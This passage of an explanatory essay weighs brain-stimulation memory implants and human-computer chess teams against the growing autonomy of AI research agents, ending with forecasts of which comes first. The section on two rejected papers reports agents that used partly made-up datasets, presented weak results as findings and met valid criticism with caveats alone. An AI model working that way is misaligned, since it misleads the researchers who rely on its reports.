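When the electrodes were in the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain, patients were 15% more likely to recall a stimulated word than a matching unstimulated one. The odds of recall rose by a factor of 1.18, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.01 to 1.38, so the true benefit could be tiny or more than twice the estimate. Stimulation elsewhere lowered recall slightly, but not significantly.

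Timing also seems to matter. Nia Therapeutics, which Kahana and Daniel Rizzuto founded to turn this research into a product, reports that bursts of stimulation during poor learning raised later recall by about 20%, while bursts at random times had no effect.

Later work has focused on where to stimulate. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation’s mnemonic effects* covers 47 patients and finds that stimulating the lateral temporal cortex helped memory when the electrodes were near white matter, the bundles of fibres that link brain regions. *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation* models each stimulation site as a small sphere and estimates which brain regions have connections running through it. If these connections predict who will benefit, surgeons could choose the site for its effect on memory, whereas in these trials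 they had to put the electrodes where they expected to find seizures.

### How many extra words?

Before stimulation, Ezzyat and colleagues' lateral temporal group recalled 26.1% of the words, or 3.1 out of 12. The system stimulated about 52% of the words, which is 6.24 a list. If those words had the same chance of recall as the rest, a 15% relative gain comes to

6.24 × 0.261 × 0.15 = 0.24 words a list

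So the patient remembers about one extra word every four lists, or one for every 48 words she studies. The real gain might be a little lower, because the system picked words she was likely to forget. It might also be higher, because patients remembered more of the unstimulated words next to stimulated ones.

The group has since reported larger gains. Asharq Al-Awsat's *ابتكار واعد لعلاج فقدان الذاكرة بالذكاء الاصطناعي* puts them at 19% for patients with moderate to severe brain injuries and 28% for epilepsy patients with electrodes near white matter. If these gains applied to the whole list at the same baseline, they would raise recall from 3.1 words to 3.7 and 4.0. Rizzuto says the patients' memories improved by about as much as he would expect a brain injury to impair them. That could matter a great deal to someone who keeps forgetting what her doctor told her, but a healthy person can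 get all 12 words by writing them down.

The patients in these trials used equipment outside the body. Nia has since built a fully implanted, wireless device that records from 60 channels in four brain regions, compared with up to six channels for a commercial epilepsy implant. In three sheep, it reliably distinguished movement from stillness, which is probably much easier than predicting whether someone will remember a word. *A ‘breakthrough’ to restore memory* (Penn Today, August 2026) described the team as closer than ever to a treatment for memory loss. The FDA has given the device its breakthrough designation, which speeds up review but isn't an approval, and Nia plans to start clinical trials in 2027.

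### When stimulation makes memory worse

Both groups began this work when the evidence on memory stimulation was contradictory. In 2012 Nanthia Suthana and colleagues reported that stimulating the entorhinal area, the main gateway to the hippocampus, improved memory for places. But when Jacobs and colleagues (2016) stimulated both the entorhinal area and the hippocampus while patients learned locations and words, memory got significantly worse on both tasks (*Direct Electrical Stimulation of the Human Entorhinal Region and Hippocampus Impairs Memory*).

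Several other groups found the same. *Reporting Guidelines and Issues to Consider for Using Intracranial Brain Stimulation* lists at least six studies, including this one, in which stimulating the hippocampus or nearby areas impaired memory. It also lists three in which patients scored better after stimulation of the fornix, a bundle of fibres that carries signals out of the hippocampus. *Electrical Stimulation Modulates High γ Activity and Human Memory Performance* compares stimulation of four brain regions in 22 patients and finds that memory improved only when the lateral temporal cortex was stimulated.

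The type of stimulation, as well as its location, may have caused the failures. Jacobs and colleagues used a steady 50 pulses a second throughout learning, whatever the brain was doing. A large electrode makes many neurons fire together, which may wipe out the differences between them that carry the memory. *Theta-burst microstimulation in the human entorhinal area improves memory specificity* (Titiz, Hill and colleagues, 2017) reported a positive result in the entorhinal area with weak currents from electrodes a tenth of a millimetre wide. This would also explain why patterned pulses in the hippocampus can help memory when steady ones harm it, although no trial has compared the two in the same patients.

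### Cognitive side effects in Parkinson's patients

Memory trials usually last a few days, which is too short to show how a permanent implant affects the rest of a person's thinking. Deep brain stimulators for Parkinson's disease provide some evidence, and Bostrom cited a study of patients who have them when he argued against implants for healthy people.

In *Declining verbal fluency after DBS in Parkinson's disease* (2026), Pennings, Verwijk and colleagues tested 94 patients before surgery and about six months after. They asked the patients to say as many words as possible beginning with given letters. The average fell from 38.4 words to 36.1. Of the patients, 24% got worse and 12% got better, by a standard that should flag about 5% in each direction by chance. The patients also took longer on tests of reading and naming colours. Slower thinking didn't explain the loss of fluency, but the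 researchers suggest that slower speech might.

Parkinson's disease itself reduces fluency, so a comparison with patients who have not had surgery is more informative. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation in the Subthalamic Nucleus on Neurocognitive Function* combines studies that compared stimulators with drug treatment. Patients with stimulators had a moderate decline of about 0.55 standard deviations in fluency and a small decline of about 0.31 in learning and memory. Other mental abilities showed no clear change. The operation itself may cause the decline in fluency, because *Apathy and Reduced Speed of Processing Underlie Decline in Verbal Fluency* reports that fluency drops within about a month of surgery and changes little after that.

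These electrodes go into the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement, so a memory implant in the temporal lobe might have different side effects. Patients may accept a slight loss of fluency in return for better movement, but in a healthy person the same loss could cancel out much of the benefit of a slightly better memory.

### Would it work in a healthy person?

Nearly all the participants in the memory trials had severe epilepsy. Seizures and the drugs that control them can impair memory, and many of these patients had memory problems before the trial began. The participants were also in hospital, days after brain surgery. A device that corrects a fault in these patients' brains may not improve memory in healthy people.

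Kahana's method would plausibly work in healthy people because it corrects lapses rather than a disease. Healthy people's attention and learning also vary from moment to moment, so in principle the method could turn their bad moments into average ones.

Stimulation may do harm if it comes when memory is already working well. Remaly quotes the Pennsylvania programme's principal investigator as saying that stimulation at such times was "likely to make memory worse". The classifier often can't tell good memory function from poor. Given one word that a patient will remember and one that she will forget, it ranks them correctly 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

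The effect of these mistakes depends on how good the user's memory is. Suppose the classifier's scores follow bell curves and the system stimulates during about half the words. About one burst in five would then coincide with a word the user would have remembered anyway if the user is a patient who recalls 26% of words, compared with about one in two for a healthy person who recalls 60%. The same device could therefore help the patient but have no effect on the healthy person's memory, or even impair it. A better classifier would reduce this problem, and an implant that recorded for months would provide far more data to train one.

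So far, memory implants have only partly restored memory. Some patients with poor memories did better at remembering lists and pictures during a hospital session. The trials included people whose memories tested as normal, but too few to show whether stimulation raised anyone's memory above a healthy person's usual level.

### Recall and general intelligence

Even a large improvement in recall wouldn't by itself make someone more intelligent. People who do well on memory tests also tend to do well on tests of reasoning and vocabulary, and psychologists use the term general intelligence for what these abilities have in common. But raising one score doesn't necessarily raise the others. For example, someone can learn tricks for memorising word lists without getting better at algebra.

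A better memory could still improve thinking indirectly. A doctor can only notice that two cases are alike if she remembers the first one, and she won't look it up if she has forgotten it exists. This is the best reason to want a memory implant when notes and search engines already store so much. But the benefit would take months to appear, and a test of recalling 12 nouns wouldn't measure it.

A convincing trial of enhancement would have to measure this kind of learning in people with normal memories. Participants might study a language or a medical subject for several months, then take tests of what they remembered and whether they could apply it to new problems. The researchers would switch the stimulation on for some months and off for others, without telling the participants or the examiners when it was on. They would also need a comparison group with good software and no implants.

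The group without implants would also be needed to detect any harm from the surgery, such as some loss of verbal fluency. Comparing months with the stimulator on and off can't reveal that harm, since the electrodes are there the whole time.

The number of participants depends on the size of the benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.3 standard deviations, a trial with separate groups needs about 175 people in each. If everyone spends time with the device on and off, and their scores in the two periods have a correlation of 0.7, it needs about

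(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(1 − 0.7) / 0.3² ≈ 52 people

plus the group without implants. That is a feasible number of patients but a lot of healthy volunteers for brain surgery. Researchers could start with people who have permanent implants for epilepsy and normal memories, although those devices record from only a few sites. Nia's first trial will enrol people with memory loss, so it will test restoration.

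## Chess teams of humans and computers

In the 2000s, chess players using ordinary screens and keyboards teamed up with computers and played better than the computers did alone. No implant or headset tested so far has produced a similar result. Vinge had proposed such teams in 1993, when programs could already beat almost everybody. He hoped that letting the teams into tournaments would encourage work on augmentation, as letting computers in had encouraged work on AI. Chess engines, the programs that choose moves, have improved enormously since then, far more than their human partners.

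### From León to the freestyle tournaments

In 1998, a year after losing to Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a format he called Advanced Chess, with a PC beside each player. The Independent reported two wins each and two draws. Kasparov recalled in the New York Review of Books in 2010 that he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers a month before the match. He thought the software had cancelled out his advantage in calculation. But computers didn't make all players equal. In the 1999 Advanced Chess match, Viswanathan Anand beat Anatoly Karpov 5–1, according to The Independent.

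No computer played alone in either match, so neither could show that a team was better than a machine. The first freestyle tournament, in 2005, came closer to showing this. The website Playchess let people enter with any combination of human and computer help. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reports that two versions of Hydra, a chess supercomputer, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. One unassisted machine reached that stage, but a grandmaster with a lesser computer then "completely outclassed" it, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

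The winners were two amateurs from New Hampshire, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, with three ordinary PCs. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) gives their ratings as 1685 and 1398. In the final they beat a grandmaster and his strong colleague, who also had computers, by 2.5 to 1.5. Some of the grandmasters in the event were 1,000 points stronger than they were. Under the Elo rating system, a player D points weaker than an opponent should score on average

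1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

of the available points. For a gap of 1,000 that is 0.3%, so without computers the amateurs would have had almost no chance.

Kasparov concluded that "weak human + machine + better process" had beaten both a strong computer alone and a strong player with a worse process. Enthusiasts for human-machine teams often repeat this. But the two amateurs were weak only when playing without a computer. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they explain that they usually picked three or fewer candidate moves, analysed different lines separately and then compared several engines' evaluations. They knew which kinds of position each engine misjudged. At one point in the final they rejected the move that nearly every engine ranked first, because another move would force their opponent to misplace his queen. Stephen had also tested the opening in hundreds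 of practice games.

At the second event, in 2006, a team using Hydra's hardware came first. Nickel reports in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that Vasik Rajlich came second with Rybka, the engine he had written, and that Rybka without him came third. This is the nearest thing to a fair comparison, since the same engine played with and without a person. But the two finished only one place apart in one tournament, and Rajlich may have had better hardware. The organisers planned to give players more time again so that people could contribute more.

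Machines were catching up by June 2007. ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that a 32-processor machine playing on its own came first of 112 entrants in the qualifying stage. Even so, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) write in *Modeling the Centaur* that teams consistently took the top rank in the eight events between 2005 and 2008. (A "centaur" is a human-computer team in which the person has the final say.) ChessBase reports that Cramton qualified for the eighth final under another name, so his first win was probably not just luck.

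The freestyle teams therefore probably passed the performance test for a superior joint system, though without merging.

### Correspondence chess and the problem of draws

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move, and the international federation allows engines, so every serious player works with one. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (Edwards, 2023), written by the winner of the 32nd world championship, describes what has happened to the game.

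Edwards used to win by finding things the engines missed. In one game, they favoured a line that left him a pawn ahead, but he saw that his opponent could permanently block the extra pawn because the two sides' bishops would be on squares of opposite colours. He played a different move, reached an ending with rooks still on the board, and won.

Winning a game of correspondence chess has become very hard since engines began to rely on neural networks. Hans Berliner, an earlier world champion, won his title with twelve more wins than losses. Jon Edwards won his with two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from an opponent's clerical error. Edwards writes that strong events now regularly end with every game drawn.

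A person may see further ahead than the engine and still only draw, so a drawn result doesn't show what people still add. In the world final, Edwards spent dozens of moves manoeuvring to force his opponent's pawn forward. He believed the plan would have worked, but it needed more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which the rules treat as a draw.

Suppose 98% of games between centaurs and unassisted engines are drawn, and the centaurs win the rest. They would score 51%, which corresponds to a rating advantage of 7 points. They would need about 300 games to get six wins, and if the two sides were equally strong, one side would win all six decisive games about 3% of the time. Correspondence events can't test centaurs against unassisted engines, because both players use engines.

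The evidence gives a range for when human help stopped adding measurable strength. Teams were still winning in 2008. Edwards's examples of people outthinking engines include a game from 2017 and the world final that began in 2020, but by 2023 he saw little left for people to do. Human help probably stopped mattering in fast games before slow ones, since people need time to check an engine's work. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* says people and engines still research openings together, but the page promotes a database of correspondence games. Researchers haven't narrowed the range much. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) mapped 84 groups of recent chess studies and found that human-AI collaboration was among the less explored topics.

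### Knowing when to overrule the machine

A person paired with a chess engine improves on its play only when she rejects one of its moves and chooses a better one.

A hypothetical player overrules her engine in half of the positions where it is wrong, and always finds a good move when she does. She also overrules it in 5% of the positions where it is right, and always plays a bad move instead. These rates stay the same as the engine improves. The table shows the results for 1,000 positions.

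| Engine's mistakes | Mistakes she corrects | Good moves she spoils | Team's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| 91 | 45 | 45 | 91 |
| 20 | 10 | 49 | 59 |

With the weakest engine she removes almost a third of the mistakes. With the best one she nearly triples them, although her judgement is as good as before. If the engine errs with probability e, and she catches a share h of its errors and wrongly overrules a share f of its good moves, she helps only while

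e × h > (1 − e) × f

With the best engine, she breaks even if she spoils only about 1% of its good moves. In practice, a better engine's remaining mistakes are also harder to spot, so h falls too. She can always avoid hurting the team by never interfering, but then the team plays exactly as the engine would alone.

Shoresh and Loewenstein used chess programs to simulate something like a human-computer team. The team consisted of Maia, which learned only from human games and imitates strong amateurs, and Leela, which learned only by playing itself. Whenever they disagreed, a "manager" program chose between their moves. Playing alone against the same opponent, Maia scored 40% and Leela 35%. With a strong engine as manager, the team scored 48–50%, although that engine at its strongest would have scored 94% choosing its own moves.

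A manager that had never been taught chess did better still, at 54%. It had learned which team member to trust in each position from game results alone. The researchers suggest that the expert assumed its teammates would follow up a good move as well as it would. An idealised manager that could simulate both players and the opponent reached 80%, so the other managers missed most of the possible gain.

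The researchers then kept Maia the same and gave it stronger partners. With a moderately stronger Leela, the team still beat its better member. With the two strongest versions of Leela, neither practical manager could produce any gain. The idealised manager still could, because Maia was right in a few positions that mattered a lot, but the practical managers couldn't identify those positions. No real people took part, and the human in a good centaur can do more than choose between two moves, for instance by asking the engine to look deeper.

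### From the human period to the AI period

*Cyborg periods*, an essay from the ACS research group, generalizes from chess to other fields. A field starts in a human period, when people clearly outperform machines. It may then enter a cyborg period, when the two are roughly comparable but have different strengths, and teams of both outperform either alone. In the AI period, the human contribution is "negligible to negative". The essay places chess and go in the AI period, programming and trading arguably in the cyborg period, and leading a company in the human period. It adds that some fields may skip the cyborg period and others may never leave it.

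In chess, the cyborg period outlasted the contest between people and machines. Kasparov thought that by about 2004 computers had become too strong for matches against people to be interesting, but human-computer teams were still winning tournaments four years later. A person can therefore be worse than a machine overall and still improve its performance. Counting from León, the period lasted at least ten years and perhaps more than twenty.

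The pattern describes chess well but explains less than it seems to. Different strengths make a better team possible, but someone still has to know whose judgement to follow. The essay partly acknowledges this when it says good teams will need special workflows and a sound understanding of the AI's weaknesses.

### Teams outside chess

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested the idea much more widely in a 2024 meta-analysis in Nature Human Behaviour. They combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the teams did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

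Teams tended to gain from working together when the person was the better partner and to lose from it when the AI was, which fits the overruling example. They also did better at creating things, such as text, than at making decisions, though only about a tenth of the data came from creative tasks. These are averages, and few of the teams had practised as Cramton and Stephen had.

Ciancarini and Pareschi also distinguish teams that outperform the person alone from teams that outperform both the person and the machine. This distinction matters when interpreting newer trials. In 2026, Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported the final results of a Swedish breast-screening trial of more than 100,000 women. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for the standard method, in which two radiologists read each scan. The result is valuable for patients, but the trial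 had no AI-only group, so we can't tell whether radiologists with AI did better than the AI would have done alone.

In 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues compared doctors using GPT-4 with GPT-4 alone. When deciding how to manage patients in written cases, doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, but about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the doctors' own judgement added nothing measurable.

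People can also fail to get the right answer from a machine that can produce it. In another 2025 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the public medical scenarios to assess. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a group that didn't use them. This was partly because they left out important details or didn't act on good suggestions. The models in both studies are now old. Newer ones may ask better questions, which would help a team, but they also make fewer mistakes for a person to correct.

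### Would a faster link have saved the centaurs?

A neural interface would have saved teams of humans and computers very little time. In the first freestyle tournament, each side had 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, or 75 minutes for a game of 60 moves. If it took two seconds to enter a move, an instantaneous interface would have saved two minutes.

A neural interface might have helped more with communication between player and engine. Kasparov complained that at León he had little time to consult his computer, and Cramton and Stephen had to direct three computers. In a fast game, someone who could direct an engine by thought might have examined a few more lines.

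Correspondence chess shows how little a faster interface would matter. Players have days for each move, so a slow keyboard hardly limits them, yet their contribution has shrunk almost to nothing. They lack the ability to recognise the engine's rare mistakes. An implant that improved their chess judgement could help, but it would probably have to do much of the engine's work. The pair would then be mostly machine, as Shulman expected of hybrids in general.

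### Where chess is a poor guide

Chess gives machines unusual advantages. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole board, and everybody agrees what counts as winning. An engine can also play itself millions of times and learn from every result, which isn't possible when treating a patient or launching a product.

Open-ended work also needs someone to decide what is worth doing. A patient may prefer a shorter life at home to a longer one in hospital, and even a skilled doctor has to ask her to find out. People also often know things that nobody has written down, such as which supplier can't be trusted. In these cases a person can improve the result even if the machine reasons better.

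Some of these advantages are likely to last longer than others. Having information the machine lacks is the easiest advantage to lose, because people can supply that information themselves or at the machine's request. People may go on choosing goals for much longer, but they needn't be involved at every step. A patient can state her wishes once and leave the rest to others. Responsibility depends on law and custom, so a hospital may require a doctor's signature long after the doctor's corrections have stopped helping.

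It is also harder to notice when that has happened in open-ended work. A chess player who keeps overruling a better engine will see her rating fall, but a manager who overrules a good forecast may never learn what would have happened if she had followed it, and can go on believing she improved it.

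## AI research agents and the forecasts for both paths

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes many steps towards a goal, such as writing code, running it and fixing errors. AI companies now use agents in their own research. Chess is a poor guide to this kind of open-ended work. The use of agents in research could also affect which milestone comes first, because agents that could improve AI without help would make the remaining steps towards machine autonomy happen much sooner.

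### How long a task can an agent finish?

The best-known measure of autonomy comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it should succeed with a given reliability. The length is the time a human expert needs, and the agent may finish much sooner. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out the calculation:

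1. METR times skilled people on a set of software and research tasks.
2. Each model attempts every task about eight times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve has the form

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^β]

where t is the human time for a task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer.

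Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) released new estimates in January, based on more tasks. They range from 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 to 5 hours 20 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

METR's test can hardly measure newer models. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every 89 days, going from 5 hours to 66 takes about eleven months. Opus 4.6 had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just 5 of those and estimated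 the times for the rest.

The horizon also shrinks quickly when the user wants reliability. For Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives horizons of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, from METR's older set of tasks. Those two points imply a β of about 0.58, which would put the 90% horizon at roughly 7 minutes on the same curve. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus criticizes METR for giving no figures for 95% or 99%. The criticism is fair because a person who must check every result is still supervising. But the 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate to the 50% one, so low reliability delays useful autonomy but doesn't show that progress has stopped.

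### From test tasks to real work

All of METR's tasks involve software or research, and METR acknowledges in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) that AI ability varies greatly between kinds of task. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic even as software work. A program scores every task, only a few penalize mistakes, and none involves dealing with other agents. He also considers METR's sample of human testers small and biased.

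Records from inside AI companies support the critics. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates that extend METR's scale to the latest models are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure.

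Part of this gap arises because METR's times are for generally skilled programmers, and a specialist who knows the code might be up to ten times as fast. Even a tenfold difference would leave the estimates three or four times too long.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say their agents do

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern". Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that "can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge the results and decide which systems to scale up. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. By OpenAI's definition, the intern does supervised work, which is the first step towards machine autonomy.

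OpenAI reported better results two months later, in the November update to its *Research acceleration*. Agents completed 46% of tasks of two to four hours on their own, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run but only 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve models to users. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that the rise may also reflect researchers learning to hand over the tasks that agents do well. For its September figures, OpenAI had used one of its own AI agents to judge which tasks succeeded.

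According to Infobae, the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had spotted key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but only worked well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later stages of training still credited people with every idea they named. These are recollections from a handful of employees, but they are early signs that Codex is doing more than carrying out instructions.

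Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise the work that Anthropic counts as led by Claude, although the word "leads" suggests independence. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and no outside group has repeated the measurement. The increase probably reflects a real change in how Anthropic's staff work, but it doesn't establish that Claude makes a quarter of the important decisions.

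The volume of code is an even poorer guide to productivity. Anthropic's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they once had, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents working without a supervisor. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, they gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. The human researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as they would any submission.

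The agents did all the engineering without help. The authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents started well, with hypotheses close to the authors' own. They then tested those hypotheses on small datasets, some of which they had made up, and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never changed direction again. They asked other AI systems for reviews dozens of times, and when the reviews raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half the $3,000 budget unspent, and both exceeded the conference's length limits.

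This resembles the problem of the chess player who can't tell when to overrule her engine. The agents received good criticism and had plenty of resources, but they didn't recognise that the criticism meant they needed a new approach.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. The graders may also have favoured the methods they had chosen themselves. But blind review can also be unreliable. Two NeurIPS committees that judged the same papers disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Both companies have since released stronger models, which might do better.

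Agents do much better when they can aim at a fixed score, and they have beaten human experts in some contests of this kind, but even there the results are mixed. METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a task volunteers had worked on for two years. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two models gained about 1% and 1.5%. People need about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1%, so $10,000 of human labour would have produced a gain of about 4%.

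### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Agents can speed up research a great deal without doing any of it independently. In August 2026 Anthropic described a large speed-up from AI, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher.

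METR then spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

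The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic's August statement was about how much AI had sped up research, while METR's figure covers acceleration from every cause. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the rise, AI alone would have brought it to

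1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

which is still less than a doubling.

The evidence for either figure is hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's estimate drops to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

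Staff surveys don't settle the matter. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. If they were right, the work they speed up would have to be a small part of what limits progress. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. METR's own research had also found that people judge such gains badly.

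Anthropic told METR that the speed-up came mainly from AI assistance, not autonomous work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. So agents can do supervised work, and their share of it is growing fast, but they haven't shown that they can reliably do independent research, and they are even further from doing general expert work.

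### When forecasters expect thinking machines

Forecasts of the next steps differ by decades, partly because forecasters define those steps differently. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in its original *AI 2027* scenario that agents would by now complete coding tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take more than a year. Naam calculates that this forecast overstates the length of the real research tasks agents can complete by a factor of more than 100. The group had warned that benchmark times and real ones might differ widely, and it has since revised its forecasts.

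Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, is more alarmed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and nearly all of that research is automated by the end of the year. Todd extends a steep curve from a few months of Anthropic's own ratings, so the dates could easily be wrong by years.

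On the forecasting site Metaculus, the typical forecast in July 2026 was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". The weaker milestone requires a single system to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam, resolve ambiguous sentences and play an old video game. The stronger one adds a two-hour Turing test with hostile questioners, broad expert knowledge, programming and the ability to assemble a model car. A system could do all of this and still choose its research questions badly, while a system that was brilliant at research would fail if it had no robotic hands to build the car.

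The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026 using a much harder standard, which requires AI to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it did. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 2047. The 2050 date assumes that AI meets the standard, so the median without that assumption is later. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert underestimates progress.

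Of these definitions, the institute's is the closest to general expert work, the third step. An autonomous thinking machine should arrive earlier, because it needs independence and much, but not all, of that breadth.

### Forecasts for neural enhancement

Forecasters have paid far less attention to enhancement. There seems to be no expert survey or major forecasting question about when implants will improve a healthy person's thinking, and the dates companies give are little help. Musk's guess of 2027 at the latest for people without disabilities looks too early, and Merge Labs speaks only of decades. The range Altman reported, 2025 to 2075, also covers AI overtaking people.

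The clearest forecasts come from a 2023 forum discussion. The opening post, *We have to Upgrade*, argues that people must become superintelligent themselves to keep control of AI. It forecasts human-level AI in three or four years, loss of control two or three years after that, and an "upgrade" of the human mind in about fifteen years, with "very big error bars".

Two replies were much more pessimistic. One reader put the chance of an upgrade in fifteen years at "essentially zero". He argued that even if a prototype already made chimpanzees much cleverer, adapting it for people and testing it would take about that long. He thought thirty years was possible if science and medical regulation both changed radically, but he expected that only if superintelligence came first. Another reader had begun a doctorate in neuroscience because he wanted to enhance intelligence. He came to expect that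 enhancement would take 50 to 75 years, partly because universities obstructed research meant to raise ability above normal.

None of them gave a test for what would count as an upgrade. They plainly meant something well beyond a faster cursor, and probably beyond the modest gain in memory or reasoning that counts here as better thinking. The sample is also tiny and self-selected. Still, fifteen years is not absurd for the more modest aim. On the rough timetable for Neuralink, the company would finish trials of a better interface in healthy people around 2040, and nobody has yet planned an equivalent trial of a device to improve thinking.

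### The odds of augmentation first

A simple model turns two medians into the probability that enhancement comes first. It assumes that each milestone has a constant chance of arriving in any short period and that neither affects the other. If a milestone's median is m years away, the probability that it hasn't arrived after t years is then 2^(−t/m), and

P(augmentation first) = AI median / (AI median + augmentation median)

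With the post's medians of 4 years for AI and 15 for enhancement, the result is 4/19, or 21%. If AI takes 24 years, as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expect, the result rises to 24/39, or 62%. The table also includes Metaculus's date for general AI, about 6 years away, and a median of 60 years for enhancement, which falls within the pessimistic reader's range.

| AI median | Enhancement median 15 years | Enhancement median 60 years |
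|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 21% | 6% |
| 6 years | 29% | 9% |
| 24 years | 62% | 29% |

Augmentation is more likely to come first only if a late date for AI is combined with an early date for enhancement. Those dates depend on a very demanding definition of AI and a vague definition of enhancement, so 62% is probably too high an estimate of the chance that augmentation reaches the milestones that matter here first.

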